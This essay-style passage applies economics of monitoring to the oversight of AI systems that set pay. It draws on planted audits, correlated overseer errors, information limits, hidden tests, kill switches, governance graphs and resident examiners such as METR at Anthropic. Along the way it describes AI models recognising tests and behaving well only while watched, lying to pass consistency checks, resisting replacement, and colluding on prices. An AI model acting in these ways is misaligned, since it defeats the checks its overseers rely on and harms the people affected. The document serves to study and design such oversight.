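In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor in a firm. They proposed letting the monitor keep whatever is left after paying everyone else, which makes her the "residual claimant". She then loses money if she neglects her job.

Suppose watching a crew of loaders costs the monitor effort worth 20 a day and raises the value of their work by 100. On a fixed wage, she does better by not watching. If she keeps the profit, she gains 80 a day by watching, so nobody has to check that she does.

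But her incentive is to raise profit, even if that hurts the crew. Suppose a faster pace would add another 60 to profit but do 90 worth of harm to the loaders through strain and injuries. The combined total would fall by 30, yet she would order the faster pace unless it forced her to raise wages by 60 or more. Loaders who understood the risks and could find equally good jobs elsewhere would demand an extra 90, so she would leave the pace alone. If they had nowhere else to go, she would order the faster pace and watch them closely to make sure they kept up.

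Rahman (2010) argues against making the owner the monitor in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*. An owner pays for good work herself, so once the work is done, she would save money by not verifying it. Workers can threaten to retaliate only if they expect to deal with her again.

His alternative keeps the two roles separate. Ann owns a restaurant, and every night Bob is supposed to count the till and report whether it matches the bills. If she paid a bonus for either answer, he would give that answer without counting, and a flat wage would give him no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till, and pays Bob only if his report fits what she did.

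Suppose counting takes effort worth $10 to Bob, Ann takes money one night in ten, and nobody else steals. If she paid $40 for every correct report, Bob could report a match every night without counting and earn $36 a night on average. Counting would leave him with only $30 after effort, so Ann has to pay more for the rarer answer. If she pays $100 for a correctly reported mismatch and $11.11 for a correctly reported match, counting earns him $20 a night on average, or $10 after effort. Always giving the same answer without counting also earns him $10, so slightly higher payments for both answers make counting the best choice.

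Ann can rely on Bob without watching him count. US airport security uses the same idea when it superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens. The arrangement fails if the monitor can learn the answer without checking, for example from a worker who knows which cases the owner planted.

Rahman also considers a monitor who cheats in a way that no test could reveal. Cheating is undetectable in his sense only if it produces statistically the same reports as real monitoring, however the workers behave. Those reports would still expose workers who shirk, so the owner doesn't need another monitor to prevent this kind of cheating.

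### Guards in a circle

Guards can also check on one another in a circle. In an example from Hurwicz, one guard looks after a treasure, a second checks on the first, a third checks on the second, and the first checks on the third. This works if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest. But three officials who can dismiss one another could all be corrupt together.

Myerson points out that checking a guard includes checking how well that guard checks others. The first guard has to judge how well the third checks the second, so each guard needs to know about the whole circle. He concludes that the guards need something like a common court, where all of them hear the evidence against any one of them. They judge fairly because they would otherwise lose trust in each other and might then lose their privileges to a rival group. This gives them a reason to protect one another's positions, but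 they have a reason to protect outsiders only if their own positions depend on it.

Overseers who are all honest can still make the same mistakes. Suppose each overseer misses 10% of faults. In the middle column of the table, their mistakes are independent. In the last column, all the overseers miss the same 5% of faults, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest.

| Number of overseers | Faults they all miss, independent mistakes | Faults they all miss, shared blind spot |
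|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A third overseer adds almost nothing if it shares a blind spot with the first two. Language models often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and still found that more capable models were more alike. It warns that people may rely more on AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to spot, while those mistakes also become more similar. Choosing a reviewer from a different model family should still help, but perhaps less as models improve.

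### When the overseer is a trained AI

Hurwicz, Myerson and Rahman were writing about people, so applying their answers to AI takes some inference. Rewards and penalties work only on an overseer that cares about them. The official who could gain 100 from abuse had to risk losing 500, assuming that the official gave gains and losses equal weight. If an AI overseer gave the penalty only a tenth as much weight as the gain, the penalty would have to be 5,000. If it gave the penalty no weight, no amount would be enough. Training can change an AI's behaviour whether or not the AI wants the reward, but after training, a promised reward affects its behaviour only if it has learned to value that reward.

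Paying officials well works partly because they want to keep their jobs. The threat of replacement would deter an AI overseer only if it wanted to keep its role, and such an AI might resist when its owner had good reason to replace it.

It costs an owner less to give the residual claimant's incentive to an AI than to a person. A human monitor with that incentive keeps the profit, but an owner can train an AI with profit as its score and keep the money. The AI would then have the same reason as the loaders' monitor to order the faster pace.

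A developer could instead try to build one of Hurwicz's intervenors, an AI that wants to see the rules enforced. People choose judges partly on their past conduct. An AI also has a record, but good conduct in training may not carry over to a job with more power. To know that the AI was an intervenor, the owner would already need to have solved the alignment problem for the overseer.

A circle of copies of one model would share that model's flaws and probably its temptations. But testing is more useful with copies, because a flaw found in one is likely to be in all of them, whereas Ann learns little about her next bookkeeper by testing Bob. An owner can also give an AI thousands of planted cases and reset it after each, so it can't learn the owner's habits as Bob might learn Ann's. The tests would still mislead the owner if the AI could recognise planted cases, as the call-centre manager recognised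 audit weeks. Replacing a faulty AI is also easier than replacing a person, although a successor with the same training may have the same fault.

An owner can also examine an AI's internal workings, for example with probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate things like whether a claim is true. Two models that give the same wrong answer might have reached it differently, so probes could in principle reveal mistakes that comparing the answers would miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested this with 15 models from five families, which all judged the same claims. The probes' errors overlapped at least as much as the errors in the models' written answers, and were harder to detect. The claims were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models' errors would overlap if they were overseeing an AI designer.

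People could be the final overseers, like the voters in Hurwicz's example. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains why this is difficult. AI agents can act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, especially when they interact with other agents. People also have a limited understanding of how AI agents reason. Emergency switches and attempts to undo an agent's actions may not work. Close supervision is expensive and can remove the autonomy that made the agent worth using.

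Voters don't watch every police officer, though, and people may not need to watch every decision an AI designer makes. They do need a source of information that the AI doesn't control, so they can find out when it is causing harm, and they need the power to stop it. The Uber drivers in the UK could see that their pay was falling, but finding out how the company was dividing the fares took years of trip records.

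## How could an AI designer be overseen in practice?

People who can't follow every decision an AI designer makes can still restrict it in advance, test it before use and keep the ability to stop it. But a restriction that stops a bad designer from doing harm usually also stops a good one from doing some of its work.

### Limits on what the designer can do

In the one-worker tax example, a tax at rate t lowers total surplus from 50 to 50(1 − t²). If the owner bans subsidies and caps the rate at c, the loss can't exceed 50c², whatever the designer has learned to pursue. The cap therefore limits the loss from either a badly written reward or a wrongly learned goal, even if the owner doesn't know which one it faces.

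The cap also limits the tax when a high tax would be right. Suppose a flood has damaged the town, and the public values each unit of revenue at 3 because it pays for repairs, while each unit of the worker's utility still counts at 1. The gain from a tax at rate t, compared with no tax, is then 200t − 250t², which is largest at a rate of 40%.

| Cap on the tax rate | Worst loss in an ordinary year | Best gain after the flood |
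|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 |
| 20% | 2 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Capping the tax at 20% removes 96% of the worst loss and gives up only a quarter of the best gain. The cap works this well because the work a taxpayer gives up under a low tax is worth only slightly more than the effort of doing it. In the call centre, even a tiny bonus for closing calls made the worker neglect callers' unsolved problems, so capping the bonus would have reduced wages without preventing the neglect.

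A budget would have stopped the gold mine supervisor from overpaying the miner, but it would hardly have restrained Baumann's planner, which spent almost nothing once the players acted to avoid its penalties. An owner therefore has to limit both the money a designer spends and the penalties it can threaten.

A designer restricted to revenue neutrality can only redistribute, so it has no reason to overtax people for revenue, though it can still favour some agents over others. In Baumann's experiments, this restriction made cooperation in Stag Hunt unreliable. His planner was benevolent, so the experiments did not test how well the restriction protects agents from a designer that is not.

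An owner can also limit the AI designer to a few rules that people can read. Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule to imitate their AI. It produced a lower total than a retrained AI, but players found it fairer and easier to understand.

### Limits on what the designer knows

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, work out how much information to give an AI that may be trying to do harm. In their example, a decision-maker (say, a hospital) chooses which patients get a risky treatment. The hospital knows that the treatment works for 40% of patients, but not which ones. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works for them and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

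The hospital gives the AI another patient attribute, such as the timing of irregular heartbeats, and asks how it relates to the benefit of treatment. The hospital then treats every group in which, according to the AI, at least half would benefit. It can check how many patients have the attribute and whether the reported benefits add up to 40%, but not whether the AI has assigned each benefit to the right group.

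Suppose the attribute divides 100 patients into groups of 40 and 60, and the 40 are exactly the ones who would benefit. A helpful AI reports this, and the hospital gains 40. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the group of 40 would benefit but two-thirds of the other group would. Two-thirds of 60 is also 40, so the lie passes the check, and the hospital treats 60 people who would not benefit.

The hospital can reduce this danger by choosing a rarer attribute. If it singles out only 19 patients, a hostile AI can't get the other 81 treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them, or 41, would benefit, which is more than the known total of 40.

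| Patients the AI can single out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 19 of 100 | +19 | −19 |
| 40 of 100 | +40 | −60 |

Going from 19 patients to 40 adds 21 to the best case but takes 41 from the worst. If fewer than a third of patients needed the treatment, the AI couldn't trick the hospital into treating the larger group, and the gap between the best and worst cases would grow at a constant rate. Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital limit how informative an attribute can be. When few patients need treatment, a moderately worried hospital should choose attributes that identify some patients who definitely need it and leave the rest in one group. The AI's evidence can then prove that a patient needs treatment, but never that a patient doesn't.

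This theory is about an AI that gives advice, and it assumes the AI is either entirely helpful or has goals exactly opposite to the hospital's. Applying it to an AI that sets pay takes some inference, but several earlier results suggest the same conclusion. A designer that doesn't know when a worker will leave can't reliably keep a large lead by cutting her pay at the end. In Keppo and colleagues' study, prices also stayed much closer to the competitive level when one seller had less data about its rival's past prices.

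In the example with three drivers, hiding each driver's lowest acceptable pay from the designer would give Amir back his £4 but lose the trip that Carlos would have made. The owner also has to be sure that the designer can't infer the hidden figures, because software can work out a driver's lowest acceptable pay from a year's record of the offers she accepted and refused.

### Separating the people who set, run and measure

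One body can write the objective, a second can run the designer, and a third can measure the results. In the call centre, the third body might phone a sample of callers a week later and ask whether their problems stayed solved. Dividing the work this way addresses gamed rewards, and it also makes it harder for an owner to pass off its real aim as a mistake, because the first body has put the objective on record before anyone sees the results.

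The measurements should come from data that the designer never trained on. Hu and colleagues used a stricter test, which their coding agents had not seen in training, to catch the agents cheating. Such a test loses its value if the owner keeps using it to choose between designers. Suppose 20 designers are equally good and the audit score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top scorer will on average look about 9 points better than it is. Measuring it again with a fresh sample removes this bias.

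Separate measurement costs money and delays decisions, and it works only if the third body gains nothing from a good result. If its income rises with the designer's score, it has a reason to hide faults even without a bribe. The three bodies could also do their jobs properly and still cause harm if the first one wrote a bad objective. The third body therefore needs permission to report harms that the objective leaves out, such as injuries among workers whose manager is scored on profit.

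### Tests before the designer takes over

A designer may have fitted its rules to the agents it trained with. The AI Economist's taxpayers, for example, all shared one neural network. To check whether the rules work with other agents, testers can train new ones separately, with different starting points and learning methods. Dezfouli and colleagues' AI was much less effective at steering a standard learning algorithm after training on human data than after training on the algorithm itself. Results can also change when the rules are tested on people. When endowments were most unequal, Democratic AI's rule won a narrow majority among simulated voters but lost among real ones.

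Testers can also change the environment, for instance by removing the AI Economist's limit of 10 coins on prices. If a tax works only because of that limit, its advantage should disappear. The coin-collecting agent described at the start looked competent until researchers changed its environment by moving the coin.

A comparison with a simple rule shows whether the designer is worth having at all. It also makes it possible to measure the gap between what the designer is trained to increase and what people care about. Let R be the percentage change in the designer's reward compared with the simple rule, and W the percentage change in an independent welfare score compared with the same rule. Then

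gap = R − W.

In the call centre, the simple rule is to pay no bonus, and the manager's reward is the worker's effort on closing calls. The welfare score can be the value of the work minus the burden of the effort on the worker. It leaves out wages because they only move money from the owner to the worker.

| Manager's rule | R | W | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0% | 0% | 0 |
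| Bonus of 0.5 for closing calls | +200% | −22% | 222 |
| Tiny bonus for closing calls | +100% | −29% | 129 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for both tasks | +50% | +14% | 36 |

An auditor should look at W before the gap. The tiny bonus has a smaller gap than the larger bonus for closing calls, but it does more harm. The last rule is the best of the four and still has a gap of 36, because the reward counts only one of the two tasks. The auditor should also track how the gap changes during training. If R keeps rising while W stalls or falls, the designer is probably finding ways to raise its reward that help nobody else.

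The gap does not always reveal a wrongly learned goal. The tax designer that learned to maximise hours of work had a correct reward, total surplus, but could reduce that surplus to zero once it was able to pay subsidies. Its reward and the welfare score, W, use the same formula, so both fall by 100% and the gap is zero. The harm shows up only in W, and only if somebody tests the designer with subsidies allowed. The choice of W matters too, because a platform that used its own profit as W could report a small gap however little its drivers earned.

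A designer that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues to mix tests with real tasks so that the AI can't tell them apart. If the AI has imperfect recall and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI eventually reveals its misalignment or behaves well throughout to avoid detection. A designer that misbehaved in 1% of cases would have a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once in 300 hidden tests. If it could recognise the tests, no number of them would be enough. Højmark and colleagues found with o3 that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes its grader rewards.

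### Published rules, appeals and a switch

Requiring a designer to publish its rules prevents it from charging one bidder by a secret formula, and allowing rule changes only on fixed dates prevents it from waiting until a worker has done the work and then taking everything she earned. But publication protects only agents that can act on what they read. Even if a designer published a free-fall contract in full, a learner that looks only at past payoffs would keep working unpaid.

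Advance notice also gives people time to avoid a rule. If a tax will rise from 20% to 40% in January, someone who takes 100 coins of income in December instead of January saves 20 coins. If rival employers had to publish every wage offer, each would see at once when the other raised pay, which would make it easier for them to keep wages low together.

Appeals correct individual mistakes, including those that save the owner money. Suppose software makes 100,000 pay decisions a day, 2% of them are wrong, and one in twenty of the people affected by a mistake appeals. At 15 minutes each, the 100 appeals take 25 hours of staff time a day and leave 1,900 mistakes in place. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about 20 mistakes and give the owner a much better estimate of the error rate than the appeals would. The European right to a review of pay decisions is too new for anyone to know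 how well appeals work in practice.

Being able to switch the designer off is useful only if something acceptable can replace it. When Baumann switched off his planner, for example, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma collapsed. An owner could keep a simple approved rule ready and practise switching to it in one region for a week at a time. If the region did almost as well, the designer would be adding little. If results collapsed, the owner would need a better fallback before relying on the designer further. Someone other than the operator should control the switch, because an operator who profits from the designer has a reason to leave it on.

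### Sanctions for groups of agents

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that training alone can't ensure that AI agents behave well. A model may acquire goals its developers didn't intend and ignore written principles that conflict with those goals. Agents that behave well alone may also collude when they interact. Pierucci and colleagues propose institutions that govern the agents while they work. A "governance graph" specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review evidence. Enforcers then use rewards and penalties to make following the rules each agent's best choice.

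In the pricing example, each shop gains 4 a round when both charge 8 instead of the competitive price of 6, so a sanction has to outweigh that gain. If a monitor catches high prices one time in five, the fine has to exceed 20. Suppose the monitor also wrongly accuses honest shops 5% of the time. Colluding then raises the chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed about 27, and an honest shop loses about 1.3 a round to false accusations.

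A fine deters only an agent that cares about losing money. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that models can behave differently when they detect a test, and such a model might also learn to recognise when the monitor is watching. The enforcer's job is to set payments that change what agents do, so it has the same weaknesses as any other designer. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a review of simulated economies, describes a study by Lazebnik and Shami in which tax evasion emerged when language-model agents faced a reinforcement-learning enforcer.

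Outsiders can read an explicit graph and object to it, which gives it one clear advantage over a trained habit. The proposal is mainly theoretical, but a companion paper applies it to stopping AI sellers from colluding.

### Examiners inside the company

Someone also has to check whoever owns and runs the designer. One example of how resident examiners might work is an arrangement that began in 2026 between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. It concerns the risks of building AI models rather than systems that set pay, but an outside examiner of a pay system would face many of the same problems.

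Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their findings, but it can remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

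In an early review that used this access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An examiner who had seen only published documents would probably not have revealed this disagreement to the public.

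METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, so readers at least know that they can't check the conclusions themselves.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions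 could affect its future access to companies. An examiner that wants to keep such access has a reason to be lenient, like a supervisor who hopes for favours later.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published a month before the company announced the terms, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The published disagreement suggests that METR can be critical anyway, but it doesn't resolve the concern about authority, since METR can report a problem but can't order the company to fix it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such examiners, including their funding and independence.

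More authority wouldn't solve everything, because examiners also need reliable methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so talk of "auditing" may be premature. Pay is easier to examine. An examiner inside a ride-hailing company could read the software's objective and compare passengers' fares with drivers' pay for every trip. Binns and colleagues could make that comparison only for volunteers. But the company might well call the objective commercially sensitive, so the agreement would have to list what the company may not redact.

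### A market instead of a manager

The remaining option is to do without a central designer. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built teams of AI agents in which no manager assigns the work. The agents run on the same language model but have different instructions, including when to act. At each step, the agents whose instructions match the situation bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward from the task.

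Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 8, and a correct final answer earns 10. The first agent pays its bid to the house.

| Agent | Pays | Receives from the next agent | Net result if the answer is right | Net result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 | +3 | +3 |
| Solver | 5 | 8 | +3 | +3 |
| Checker | 8 | – | +2 | −8 |

The reward for a right answer spreads back along the chain to everyone who helped. If the answer is wrong, only the checker loses at first, even if the planner made the mistake. If the checker goes bankrupt and nobody else bids to follow the solver, the solver loses its 5, so losses also spread back along the chain.

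Every agent pays a regular rent, and those with negative wealth drop out. New agents get modified versions of rich or bankrupt agents' instructions. The first time a new agent could act, its bid is set just above its rivals' bids, which guarantees it one trial. The bid then stays fixed.

On a set of mathematics problems, a market of agents limited to short answers started at 15.9% and reached 57.0% in its best run, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without those limits. The average run reached only 43.9%, so the market didn't reliably beat the single agent. It did better on financial research, where it averaged 52.5% against 45.0%. Removing the auction there lowered the average to 48.0%, while not replacing failed agents with corrected versions lowered it to 26.0%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from replacing failed agents, which a manager could also do.

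Someone still has to design the incentives. Qi and colleagues chose the rent and the rewards, and the average mathematics score fell when they multiplied the rent by ten, and when they multiplied the rewards by four or cut them to a fifth. They also chose what counts as success. If a false test result earned the reward of 10, both the checker that submitted it and the agents that set it up would prosper.

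*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) has a simpler example of a choice that someone outside has to make. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions earn 100 for every arithmetic answer. In one version they also pay a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent that is wrong more than a fifth of the time loses money on average by answering. In another there is no fine, so a wrong answer earns as much as a right one.

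Markets also leave collusion unsolved. Agents in Economy of Minds can't agree to bid low because their bids are fixed, but most traders choose their own prices. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* cites a 2023 experiment in which sellers run by GPT-4 drifted above the competitive price without communicating and came close to cartel prices once they could talk. Deleting bankrupt agents is acceptable when they are sets of instructions, but a society that used such a market to pay people would still have to decide what happens to those who run out of money.

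### Which safeguards address which failures

In the table below, "tested" means that an experiment described so far tried the safeguard, or a similar one, against that failure, whether or not it worked. "Theory" means that a mathematical model supports the safeguard. "Untested" means that the work described so far supports it only with argument, though other researchers may have tried it. Most of the tested cells concern sellers, coding agents or small games, not an AI that sets real people's pay.

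| Safeguard | Wrong objective or goal | Gamed reward | Exploited learners | Broken rules | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on payments and rules | Untested | Untested | Theory | Untested | Untested |
| Limits on information | Theory | Untested | Theory | Theory | Tested |
| Separate roles | Untested | Tested | Untested | Theory | Theory |
| Tests before use | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested | Tested |
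| Published rules, appeals and a switch | Untested | Untested | Little help to learners that look only at past pay | Theory | Published offers can make it easier |
| Sanctions under a governance graph | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested on sellers |
| Resident examiners | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| A market without a manager | No help, since someone still sets the reward | No help if the test accepts cheats | Untested | Untested | No help if agents set their own prices |
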